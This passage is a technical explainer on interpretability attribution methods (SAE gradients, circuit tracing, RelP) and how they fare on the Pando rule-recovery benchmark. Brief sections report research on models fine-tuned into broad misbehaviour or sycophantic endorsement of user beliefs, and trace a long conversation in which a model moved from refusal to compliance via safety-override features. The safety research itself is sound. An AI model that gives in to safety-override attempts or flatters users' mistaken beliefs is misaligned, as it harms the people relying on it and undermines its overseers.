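The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero, in some designs by keeping only the largest ones. The *reconstruction error*, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$, is the part of $h$ that the decoder does not reproduce.

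Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference $\Delta$ with respect to $h$. Taking the dot product of $g$ with every part of $h$ gives

$$h \cdot g = b_{\text{dec}} \cdot g + \sum_i z_i \,(d_i \cdot g) + \varepsilon \cdot g.$$

The attribution of feature $i$ is $z_i (d_i \cdot g)$, its strength multiplied by the effect of its direction on $\Delta$. This estimates how far $\Delta$ would fall if the feature were switched off. The attribution of the error is $\varepsilon \cdot g$.

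Suppose $h$ is $(3, 5, 1)$, the gradient is $(0.5, 0.1, 4)$, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, and the SAE has found two features.

| Part of $h$ | Vector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Condition" feature, strength 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| "BMW" feature, strength 5 | (0, 5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | (0, 0, 1) | 4 |

The BMW feature is more strongly active, but the condition feature has three times its effect, which is why gradients are needed. The error makes up only 1/35 of the squared length of $h$, so the reconstruction looks excellent. But the error accounts for two-thirds of the total attribution, because SAE training penalises its size and not its effect on the answer. Errors can be larger in real SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an ordinary SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, and its error was about 16% of the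 squared length.

### From a feature back to a field

These attributions describe features inside the network, but the investigator wants to know which input field matters. There are three ways to connect the features to input fields.

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to rely on its text label. A language model usually writes the label after reading the passages that activate the feature most, so the label describes what the feature responds to in general text and may not describe what the feature does in a model trained to buy cars.

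Another way is to look at where in the prompt the feature is active. A feature that is active on the word "used" may well concern the car's condition. But later layers mix information between positions, and features are often active in many places. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that a typical feature of a published Gemma-2-2B autoencoder was active at 103 positions across 384 text sequences. Noël also trained six autoencoders from the same starting point with slightly different settings. Any two of them agreed on where a given feature was most active only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random choices among its active positions. A single car description has fewer positions to choose from, but the position where a feature is most active still depends partly on which autoencoder the investigator uses.

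The third way is to keep following the gradient. Suppose a small change to one token's embedding changes the feature strengths at position $p$ by $\delta z_{i,p}$ and the error there by $\delta \varepsilon_p$. The resulting change in the logit difference is approximately

$$\delta \Delta \approx \sum_p \Big[ \sum_i (d_i \cdot g_p)\, \delta z_{i,p} + g_p \cdot \delta \varepsilon_p \Big].$$

Gradient saliency measures the left-hand side directly. The right-hand side splits the same quantity into labelled parts and an unlabelled remainder. This split could help explain how a field affects the answer, but it isn't needed to identify which field does. The SAE gradients in *Pando* come from a similar backward pass, but it stops at the features, and GPT-5.1 then has to infer the fields from the feature labels.

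### Results in *Pando*

Zhong and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma, with labels from the website Neuronpedia. For each car, the readout lists about 20 features at each of the 26 layers, or roughly 520 in all. For the used BMW and the model that buys only used cars, the strongest feature at the first layer has the label "code structure and related programming concepts". At the last layer, the top five are:

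| Label | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Artistic or cultural expressions | −7.44 |
| Legal or structured standards | −6.59 |
| No description | −5.09 |
| Scientific terminology | −4.59 |
| Dialogue or quoted speech | +4.25 |

None of these labels suggests that the car's condition affects the model's decision. Four of the five features push towards "no", although the model accepts this car. The final normalisation is a likely reason. With an ordinary gradient, it makes the attributions at the last layer, including those of the error and the bias, cancel almost exactly, so large negative values are normal even when the answer is yes. No fine-tuned weights come after this layer, so its gradient can't show how the model combined the fields.

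The researchers also tried four other ways of choosing which features to show:

- The first picks the features with the largest activation at the last position.
- The second compares the average activations for accepted and rejected cars and weights the differences by the gradient.
- The third favours features that are strong here but rare in general text, using TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that multiplies a feature's average activation by the logarithm of its rarity.
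- The fourth keeps only those TF-IDF features whose labels contain words such as "brand" or "price", which cuts the list from about 520 to 137.

The table gives accuracies on the car and film models, in per cent.

| Features shown | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attribution (SAE gradients) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Largest activation | 73.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
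| Yes/no difference | 73.6 | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| TF-IDF | 72.3 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| TF-IDF, filtered by label | 73.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| None (examples only) | 74.0 | 72.8 | 73.7 |

Filtering by label gives the best SAE results in the last two columns, about a point and a half above the baseline. Its confidence intervals there are about 1.4 times as wide as the others, so it was probably tested on half as many models, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

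The variance decomposition shows that the SAE readouts fail in different ways.

| Readout | Field identity | Added by field value | Added by rule membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE gradients | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SAE, largest activation | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| SAE, TF-IDF | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |

Like logit lens scores, TF-IDF scores depend mostly on which field is being scored. A car's feature labels mention condition an average of 110 times when the rule ignores condition and 123 times when the rule uses it, but they never mention colour. SAE gradients avoid this bias, but their scores are also almost unrelated to the rule. The average AUC is 0.50 for SAE gradients and 0.51 for both TF-IDF and the logit lens.

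### Why the features didn't help

One possible explanation is that the labels are too general. On average, only 0.2 to 0.3 of the labels in an SAE-gradient readout mention any particular field, so GPT-5.1 has almost nothing to connect to the car. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered TF-IDF list is full of car-related labels and barely helped. However, that list ignores how features affect the answer. Selecting features by both their effect and their label might work better, but none of the five readouts does this.

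The features might also be out of date, because Google trained the autoencoders before Zhong and colleagues trained the car models. If training on cars gave a model a new direction meaning "the deciding field favours yes", the autoencoder would have no feature for it. The direction would end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over features that overlap with it, regardless of their labels.

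Zhong and colleagues' data-mixing test is indirectly relevant to this. The general text came from either FineWeb, a collection of web pages, or Dolci, a set of instructions with responses. The accuracies in each row below cover 60 car models, with rules of up to three fields.

| Training data | SAE gradients | Examples only | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars only | 80.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 |
| Cars and instructions | 82.5 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
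| Cars and web text | 80.1 | 78.4 | 87.0 |

Even with mixing, SAE gradients never gained more than 1.7 points over the examples. This makes outdated features a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. Measuring the reconstruction error on the car models, or training new autoencoders on them, would test this explanation more directly.

Some of the signal may be in the SAE's reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$. The SAE-gradient readout lists only features, so GPT-5.1 can't determine whether they account for most of the decision or very little of it. Comparing $\varepsilon \cdot g$ with the features' attributions would show this, but it wouldn't give the investigator a field name, because the error has no label.

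The diagnostics score the text of the labels, and in the SAE-gradient readouts the labels almost never mention the interior or fuel economy. Nearly all the scores for these fields are tied at zero, which makes the AUC about 0.5 however the features behave. An AUC of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the features lack information about the rule.

The colour results hint that the labels contain some information about the rule. In the largest-activation readout, an average of 2.6 labels mention colour when the rule uses it and 0.0 when it doesn't, and the activation-weighted scores are 58.7 and 0.9. Yet the AUC is only 0.57, which is what we would expect if colour features appeared for about one in seven cars from models with a colour rule and almost never otherwise. For those few cars, the readout would point to the right field. The weighted scores for price and condition, however, are slightly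 lower when the rule uses them. The colour result could also come from a handful of models.

A better diagnostic would compare each feature's attributions, without using its label, between models that use a field and models that don't. This could show that the SAEs had isolated the rule and only the labels were at fault. But GPT-5.1's accuracy matters more to an investigator who relies on the published labels, and the labels didn't improve it.

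### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing does follow the features back to the input. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2025, using *transcoders*, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the same vector it receives. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of features:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i.$$

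The method then holds the attention weights and normalisation fixed, so that the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear. The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible output words. The edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ has the weight

$$W_{A \to B} = z_A \,(d_A \cdot g_B),$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient of $B$'s input with respect to the residual stream at the point where $A$ adds to it. This is the attribution formula for SAE features, with another feature in place of the logit difference.

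Following the edges backwards leads to the prompt. Suppose the word "used" supplies 3 of the 4 units of input to a feature for second-hand goods, and that feature adds 2 to $\Delta$. The contribution of "used" through this feature is then $\frac{3}{4} \times 2 = 1.5$. Adding up the contributions of all the paths from a field's tokens would give one score per field, as RelP does.

*Pando* gave GPT-5.1 the graph instead of such scores, including each node's position, label and activation and each edge's weight. Because the graphs were so large, Zhong and colleagues kept only features relevant to the fields, then cut the text to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit. Without explanations from the model, accuracy was slightly below the examples-only baseline in every scenario: 73.0% against 74.4% for cars, 71.2% against 73.6% for films and 75.6% against 76.8% for policy decisions. Each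 figure has a margin of about four points, so circuit tracing may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it improved it.

The filtering could have removed the most useful information. If the path from "used" to "yes" runs through a feature labeled "code structure", a filter for car-related features deletes the connection, leaving GPT-5.1 with many features about cars but no route from any of them to the answer. Shortening the text may have cut more routes. Zhong and colleagues suggest better ways of presenting circuit-tracing results as future work, and adding up the paths for each field would be an obvious one to try.

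Outdated features are a less convincing explanation here than for SAEs. The fine-tuning left the MLPs unchanged, so the transcoders still approximate the right functions, though perhaps on unfamiliar inputs. Holding attention fixed hides any part of the rule that works by redirecting attention, but RelP has the same limitation and still finds the fields. The *Pando* result is therefore weak evidence about attribution graphs themselves, but much better evidence that a language model gains little from reading a long, filtered graph.

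### Finding features that cause a behaviour

SAE gradients have a better record when the goal is to find which internal features cause a behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used them at OpenAI to study models that sometimes misbehave. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on a particular response. Their attribution for feature $i$ is

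$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The loss falls as the response becomes more probable, so the minus sign gives positive scores to features that promote the response. Subtracting the average gives a score of zero to features that are equally active everywhere. For example, a feature for lists of items might be equally active in every car description, but multiplying its strength by its effect without subtracting the average could still rank it highly.

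Dupre la Tour and Mossing compute this score for a bad and a good response to the same prompt, then average the difference between the two scores over many pairs. They distinguish their method from ranking features by the gradient alone, which finds the features that could produce a response most effectively. Attribution also requires a feature to be active in the prompt, so it is a better guide to which features produced the response.

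In their first case, a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information had started to misbehave more broadly. From 35 pairs of responses, they selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. They tested each feature by *steering* (adding or suppressing its direction while the model writes) and had GPT-5 grade the responses. For comparison, they selected another 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger.

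The second case, with 148 pairs, concerned a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Attribution again found more features that could change the behaviour. The top feature was the same in both cases. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

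The steering tests are good evidence that SAE features can affect behaviour and that attribution helps find the ones that do. They don't show which words in a prompt activated the provocative feature. The behaviours tested also suit SAEs better than a planted rule does, because a provocative tone is a concept that may run through a whole response, and ordinary text contains many examples of it. "Used cars get a yes" is an arbitrary link between two concepts, and nothing about training on ordinary text would lead an autoencoder to form a feature for it. Comparing good and bad cases isn't enough to solve this, since *Pando*'s yes/no-difference readout also combines a contrast with gradients and scored no better than the baseline.

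### Sparse feature circuits and Matryoshka attribution

Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE attributions to build *sparse feature circuits*, small networks of features that carry out a task. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues reused four versions of it, along with four arithmetic tasks, to compare ways of ranking SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B.

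Their own method, also called Matryoshka attribution, learns the ranking by trial and error. Every feature has an adjustable score, and each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random number $k$ of features to keep.
2. Give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its score, so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Blend each feature's value with its value on a paired prompt that has a different answer, using more of the paired value the lower the weight.
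4. Adjust the scores to make the original answer more likely.

Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores have to work for both small and large sets of features. On average, the first step gives a version of integrated gradients, and later steps improve on it. The reconstruction error has its own score, so its effects aren't attributed to the features.

To evaluate a ranking, Arora and colleagues keep the top features, replace all the others with their values from the paired prompt, and measure the logit difference that remains. On their scale, 0 is the result with everything replaced and 1 is the full model's result. The table gives averages over sets of kept features of different sizes, for the four tasks of each kind. Node Pruning and DBM are older methods that also learn which parts to keep.

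| Method | Subject-verb agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| DBM | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Node Pruning | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Activation difference times gradient | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Random order | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Matryoshka attribution scores highest by a wide margin, but its score of 6.7 means that the selected features favour the correct verb several times more strongly than the full model does. The score is this high partly because the selection leaves out features that favour the other verb. An accurate description of the full model would have to include those features, so the score isn't a pure measure of accuracy.

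Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the scale has no upper limit and add a second measure, *compactness*, which is higher for small sets that still produce the right answer. On SAE features, integrated gradients average 0.65 for agreement and 0.50 for arithmetic, while Node Pruning and DBM stay between 0.20 and 0.34. Simple gradient methods can therefore find small sets of features that account for much of the model's performance on these tasks. Across the component types they tested, Matryoshka attribution beats or comes close to integrated gradients on compactness.

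The paired prompts make this problem easier than the one in *Pando*. A pair for subject-verb agreement might differ only in whether the subject is "key" or "keys". Whoever writes the pair already knows that the decision depends on the subject's number, so the remaining task is to find the features that carry this information. In *Pando*, the investigator has ten random cars that usually differ in many fields, and has to discover which difference matters.

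### Attribution over long conversations

The size of attribution graphs is a bigger problem in long conversations than in car descriptions. Der and colleagues reduce it by training an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model. Each turn then gets a single set of features, and the weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's strength multiplied by its average effect over the turn's tokens. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes over four layers, compared with 128,000 for an ordinary SAE.

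Averaging over a turn removes details about individual words and keeps properties of the whole message. For example, one message wrongly gave 95 as the largest number under 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE found features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE also found one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles.

In a 14-turn conversation, a model went from refusing a request to complying and finally to repetitive nonsense. Using turn-averaged features, Der and colleagues traced back from the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and further back to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary SAE features, the trace reached "chemical compound names" and "JSON". This is one conversation, and they assembled the final graph by hand. They also checked the edges with 36,000 interventions, changing one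 feature and measuring the effect on another. The predicted direction was nearly always right, but the predicted sizes were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones, and less accurate in longer conversations.

They also tested which part of the input matters. They wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with 12 paragraphs on different subjects, then asked eight questions that each called for one of the paragraphs. The table shows how much of the attribution to the system prompt went to the relevant paragraph under a neutral request, and how many percentage points the question added.

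| Question | Relevant paragraph | Share under neutral request (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's your name and who created you? | Identity | 20.2 | +1.8 |
| A message expressing hopelessness | Crisis hotline | 6.2 | +1.0 |
| What is 347 multiplied by 28? | Showing steps in mathematics | 6.2 | +0.8 |
| Which fish live near coral reefs? | Marine biology | 13.8 | +0.3 |

The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, and ordinary SAE features did about as well. But the rises were small compared with the differences between paragraphs. For the multiplication question, the mathematics paragraph reached only 7.0%, less than the 8.3% from an even split. The identity paragraph probably still ranked far above it. This resembles the field-identity bias in *Pando*, where some fields score highly whatever the rule. Der and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the scores for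 a neutral request. An investigator with a car model could similarly subtract the scores that the original Gemma gives the same cars.

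## How each method does as the rule gets deeper

The *Pando* averages combine rules that almost every method recovers with rules that almost none recover. Zhong and colleagues also report results by rule depth for the models without explanations. The tables below show these results as percentages, with about 60 models per depth.

| Accuracy | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
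| RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient saliency | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Residual-token similarity | 94.9 | 81.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| SAE gradients | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Examples only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Prefill | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| Tree vote | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 |
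| Nearest neighbour | 72.8 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 |

| Field F1 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 98.6 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 56.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 97.5 | 83.7 | 64.9 | 48.3 |
| Logit lens | 92.8 | 74.4 | 48.8 | 32.3 |
| Residual-token similarity | 93.9 | 72.8 | 47.2 | 35.7 |
| SAE gradients | 91.7 | 72.3 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 86.2 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 37.3 |
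| Examples only | 92.5 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 34.0 |
| Prefill | 97.8 | 79.3 | 44.8 | 40.9 |
| Tree vote | 93.0 | 76.2 | 57.8 | 45.0 |

RelP beats the examples-only baseline by 2.2, 6.5, 6.4 and 3.6 points of accuracy at depths 1 to 4, so its lead is largest at the middle depths. Its lead in field F1 is 6.1, 14.7, 23.4 and 22.7 points, which grows and then levels off. Gradient saliency similarly adds 14.3 points of field F1 at depth 4 but only 1.4 points of accuracy, which is within the margin of error.

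Every method has poor accuracy at depth 4. Only RelP does better than nearest neighbour, which scores 59.0%. The logit lens has a slightly lower field F1 than the examples alone, 32.3% against 34.0%. SAE gradients and circuit tracing score three or four points above the baseline, but their intervals extend about five points each way.

Precision and recall show what kind of mistake GPT-5.1 makes with each readout.

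| Method | Precision, depth 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Recall, depth 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 98.1 | 93.9 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 46.2 |
| Gradient saliency | 97.2 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 57.2 | 39.0 |
| Logit lens | 92.5 | 76.9 | 61.6 | 44.9 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 43.9 | 26.7 |
| Residual-token similarity | 93.3 | 74.1 | 59.6 | 48.7 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 42.2 | 30.0 |
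| SAE gradients | 90.3 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 95.0 | 73.3 | 47.2 | 31.8 |
| Circuit tracing | 85.6 | 70.2 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 87.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 | 31.7 |
| Prefill | 97.5 | 83.9 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 98.3 | 77.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Examples only | 91.4 | 78.7 | 56.0 | 50.1 | 95.0 | 75.4 | 39.4 | 27.5 |

Random guessing also scores higher as rules get deeper. When four of the ten fields matter, an agent that names fields at random has a precision of 40%. The logit lens is barely above that at 44.9%, while RelP reaches 80.8%. Field F1 can be misleading here because naming too many fields can raise it. An agent that named all ten fields for every depth-4 rule would have a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57.1%, slightly higher than RelP's. Tree voting's F1 may be inflated this way, because the method counts a field as named if the surviving trees use it more than average. If that picks out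 about half the fields, choosing half at random would give an F1 of 44% at depth 4, and tree voting gets 45.0%.

### Rules that are simpler than their trees

A tree that tests two fields doesn't always produce a rule that depends on both. Suppose a tree tests condition and colour, and each of its four leaves (the ends of its branches) covers a quarter of all cars. Between 40% and 60% of cars must get a yes, so exactly two leaves must be labelled yes, and there are six ways to choose them.

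| Cars that get a yes | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|
| Used white, used black | Condition |
| New white, new black | Condition |
| Used white, new white | Colour |
| Used black, new black | Colour |
| Used white, new black | Both |
| Used black, new white | Both |

Four of the six rules need only one field. The other two are cases of *exclusive or* (XOR), in which changing either field always changes the answer. "Used and white" and "used or white" aren't on the list because they accept a quarter and three quarters of cars, rather than half. These fractions are approximate for numeric fields, since their thresholds don't split the cars exactly in half.

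Wang and colleagues checked how far this happened in the 80 car models. For each rule, they searched for the one-field rule that best matched its answers on the 100 test inputs.

| Rule depth | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Rules that one field reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

The counting argument predicts about 13 one-field rules at depth 2, so ten is a little low, but that could be chance. At depth 3, exactly four of the eight leaves must output yes. Six of the 70 ways to choose those four give a rule that depends on only one field, so we would expect about two one-field rules in 20.

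Two rules of the same planted depth can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. One depth-3 model accepts every used car and rejects every new one, and all nine tools that Wang and colleagues ran recovered its rule perfectly. Another depth-3 model decides by brand, seats and price. No single field predicts more than about 56% of its answers, and the tools averaged 63% on it.

The two-field rules probably explain much of RelP's lead at depth 2. On the car models, RelP leads the examples alone by 14.9 points at that depth (91.2% accuracy against 76.3%). The published averages imply a lead of only about three points on the film models and two on the policy models. The car models may happen to have more XOR rules than the others. If the ten one-field rules among the depth-2 car models were as easy as the depth-1 rules, the examples alone would average about 54% on the other ten, and RelP about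 83%.

This gap makes sense for XOR. If the model accepts used white cars and new black ones, half of all used cars and half of all white cars are accepted. Neither field alone is associated with the answer, so ten examples give little reason to suspect either. But for every car, changing either field changes the answer, and gradients measure that sensitivity.

At depth 3, RelP leads by roughly seven points on the car model, five on the film model and eight on the policy model. This lead is more even than the one at depth 2, so it is better evidence that RelP generally helps with deeper rules.

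Zhong and colleagues' data-mixing test also shows the largest differences at depth 2, though with only 20 models for each depth and type of training data. At that depth, RelP's lead on car models was 7.9 points with instructions mixed in and 12.9 points with web text. Depth 2 also contributed most to the logit lens's unusually good average with web text. The logit lens scored 88.1% there, compared with 80.9% for the examples alone.

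### What ten examples can support

Even an investigator who knew the right fields and thresholds would still have to learn which leaves say yes. If a tree has $2^d$ equally likely leaves, the chance that none of ten random examples reaches a particular leaf is $(1 - 2^{-d})^{10}$. The investigator can copy the answer for a leaf that an example has reached and has to guess for the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. The expected accuracy is

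$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{-d}\right)^{10}.$$

The table compares this ceiling with the actual results. Its last column divides RelP's lead over the baseline by the distance from 50% to the ceiling.

| Depth | New input falls in a leaf already seen | Ceiling | RelP | Examples only | RelP's lead as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 4% |
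| 2 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 90.4% | 83.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 73.7% | 86.8% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 17% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 73.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 15% |

The accuracy and F1 trends conflict much less on this scale. RelP's accuracy lead shrinks at depth 4 largely because there is less accuracy to gain with ten examples. As a share of the possible gain, RelP helps about as much at depth 4 as at depths 2 and 3.

Someone who also knew that exactly half the leaves of a depth-3 tree lead to yes could exceed the ceiling, reaching about 93% by working out some of the unseen leaves. But GPT-5.1 doesn't have this information, and it also has to find the fields and thresholds. RelP is 16 points below the ceiling at depth 3 and 13 points below it at depth 4.

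Ten yes/no labels carry at most 10 bits of information, so they can distinguish only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules at most. To keep the number of possible rules small, suppose every numeric threshold is known.

| Depth | Ways to choose the fields | Balanced ways to label the leaves | Candidate rules | Bits needed | Wrong rules that fit ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
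| 2 | 45 | 6 | 270 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 120 | 70 | 8,400 | 13.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 210 | 35,750 | 7.5 million | 22.8 | 7,300 |

The last column assumes that a wrong rule agrees with each label half the time. Its figures are rough because some candidates are the same rule in different forms, and rules that resemble the true one agree with the labels more often. Unknown thresholds would add many more candidates.

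Identifying the right fields helps prediction less at depth 4 than at depth 3, even when the readout is just as good. At depth 4, a perfect readout of the fields would remove 7.7 of the 22.8 bits, and the remaining 15.1 bits are still more than ten labels can supply. At depth 3, only 6.1 bits would remain.

A method can also predict well without finding every field. The best one-field rule averages 70.5% on the depth-4 car models, about ten points more than RelP's rules do at that depth. This comparison is unfair to RelP because Wang and colleagues chose the field and threshold after seeing all 100 answers, so some of the 70.5% is luck. Still, the result suggests a short rule can be a sensible guess when the true rule is long.

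Accuracy and field F1 can rank two rules in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent repeatedly on a model that uses fuel economy, interior and horsepower. One run produced a rule based on fuel economy alone, which had perfect precision but 57% accuracy. Another produced a rule based on interior and price, which had 76% accuracy but only 50% precision because the model doesn't use price.

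### Gradients when conditions combine

Deeper rules could also make the gradients themselves less informative. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) defines an interaction as a case where the effect of changing several parts together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. Ordinary gradients measure the effect of one tiny change at a time, so they miss interactions.

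Take a rule that says yes only if two conditions both hold. Let $A$ and $B$ be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how firmly the network treats each condition as met, and let the output be $AB$. If $A$ is a sigmoid function of some raw score $z$, the output's slope with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial (AB)}{\partial z} = A(1 - A)\,B.$$

| $A$ | $B$ | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|
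| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.0024 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

A failing condition has a slope of 0.045 if the other one holds, but only 0.0024 if the other fails too. The small slope is correct, since fixing one condition alone wouldn't change the answer, but it doesn't show what would happen if both changed. Raising either condition's value alone from 0.05 to 0.95 adds 0.045 to the output, while raising both adds 0.90. Second-order methods such as HETA, by Pramanik and colleagues, wouldn't help much at this point, because the mixed second derivative is also only 0.0023.

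With more conditions the problem grows quickly. If four conditions all fail at 0.05, each slope is about 0.000006.

Averaging over several inputs recovers most of the signal. If each condition holds for half of all inputs, the average slope for A is 0.024 with two conditions and 0.006 with four, so it halves with each added condition instead of falling twentyfold. Nearly all of that average comes from a few inputs, because in a four-condition rule a field has a large slope only when the other three conditions hold, which happens for one random input in eight. A sample of ten random inputs has a 26% chance of including none of these.

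An investigator can avoid this by including enough approved cases, where every condition holds and every slope is therefore large. *Pando* already does this, since half of its test inputs for each model have the answer yes.

*Pando*'s rules are also much easier for gradients than this example. The balance requirement excludes checklists on which every item must pass, since these would accept only about 25% of inputs with two items and about 6% with four. Zhong and colleagues describe shallow trees as capturing checklists, but they acknowledge that the three-condition policy rule they use as an illustration doesn't meet the requirement.

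In *Pando*'s randomly labelled trees, moving one field across its threshold takes the input to a different leaf. Half the leaves are labelled yes, so the new leaf has a different answer 67% of the time at depth 2, 57% at depth 3 and 53% at depth 4. In a checklist, the answer changes 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time at those depths. A typical field in a *Pando* rule is thus decisive for more than half of all inputs, however deep the rule is. Gradients should fade much faster with depth on real checklists that few cases pass, unless the investigator includes approved cases.

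Gradient norms work particularly well on XOR rules, which are common at depth 2. With an output of $A(1-B) + B(1-A)$, the slope for A is $A(1-A)(1-2B)$. Its size is 0.043 whether the conditions hold or fail, and only its sign changes. Averaging signed scores would therefore cancel the signal, but gradient saliency and RelP avoid this because they use lengths, which have no sign.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested attribution methods on logical relations and found that XOR was a typical source of difficulty. It also argues that XOR is an exception in most real domains. If so, XOR is more common in *Pando* than in most real decisions, and gradients' large lead at depth 2 on the car models probably overstates how much they would help elsewhere.

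### Where the missing fields go

At depth 4, four in five of the fields that GPT-5.1 names with RelP's help are correct, but it misses more than half of the fields that matter. It could miss them because of RelP's scores, the small number of examples, or the way GPT-5.1 turns these into a rule.

The scores clearly affect recall. GPT-5.1 gets the same examples and instructions with every method, but its recall at depth 4 is 46.2% with RelP and 27.5% without a readout. It is harder to tell whether the scores get worse as rules get deeper, because Zhong and colleagues report the variance decomposition and the AUCs only for all four depths combined. They released the results behind these diagnostics, along with each model's depth, so anyone could calculate them separately for each depth.

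The pooled AUCs limit how poorly RelP can score the relevant fields of depth-4 models. These models supply about 40% of all relevant fields, because a depth-4 rule has four relevant fields and a depth-1 rule has only one. RelP's AUC averages 0.90 over the ten fields, so even if its scores were perfect at the other depths, the relevant fields in depth-4 models would need an AUC of at least 0.75. For gradient saliency, which averages 0.85, the minimum is about 0.62. These figures compare relevant fields with irrelevant ones from models of every depth, so they would not reveal a problem in which the irrelevant fields of deep models also get high scores.

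RelP improves GPT-5.1's choice of fields but hardly changes how many it names, which can be estimated from precision and recall. With RelP at depth 4, GPT-5.1 finds 46.2% of the four fields, or 1.85 on average. Since 80.8% of the fields it names are correct, it names about 2.3 per rule. The estimate is 2.2 without a readout and 2.4 with the logit lens.

If all of the 2.3 fields that GPT-5.1 names on average were correct, recall would be 57%. With RelP, recall is 54 points below 100%. About 43 of those points are missing because GPT-5.1 names too few fields, and only 11 because it names wrong ones. Without a readout, wrong choices account for 27 missing points.

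The rules may be short because of the prompt, which includes the instructions to describe the rule "as concisely as possible" and "Use Occam's Razor". The examples may also be a reason. When thresholds are free to vary, some rule with one or two fields will usually fit all ten examples, so a third field isn't needed. Every method in the main comparison uses the same prompt, so the published results can't separate these two explanations.

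For the colour, horsepower and drivetrain model, GPT-5.1 left out horsepower even though RelP gave it a high score. The output of Claude Code's program had also shown that "horsepower at least 438" matched eight of the ten examples. This is the best evidence against GPT-5.1, but it is a single case, and its prompt included an instruction to start with one or two fields.

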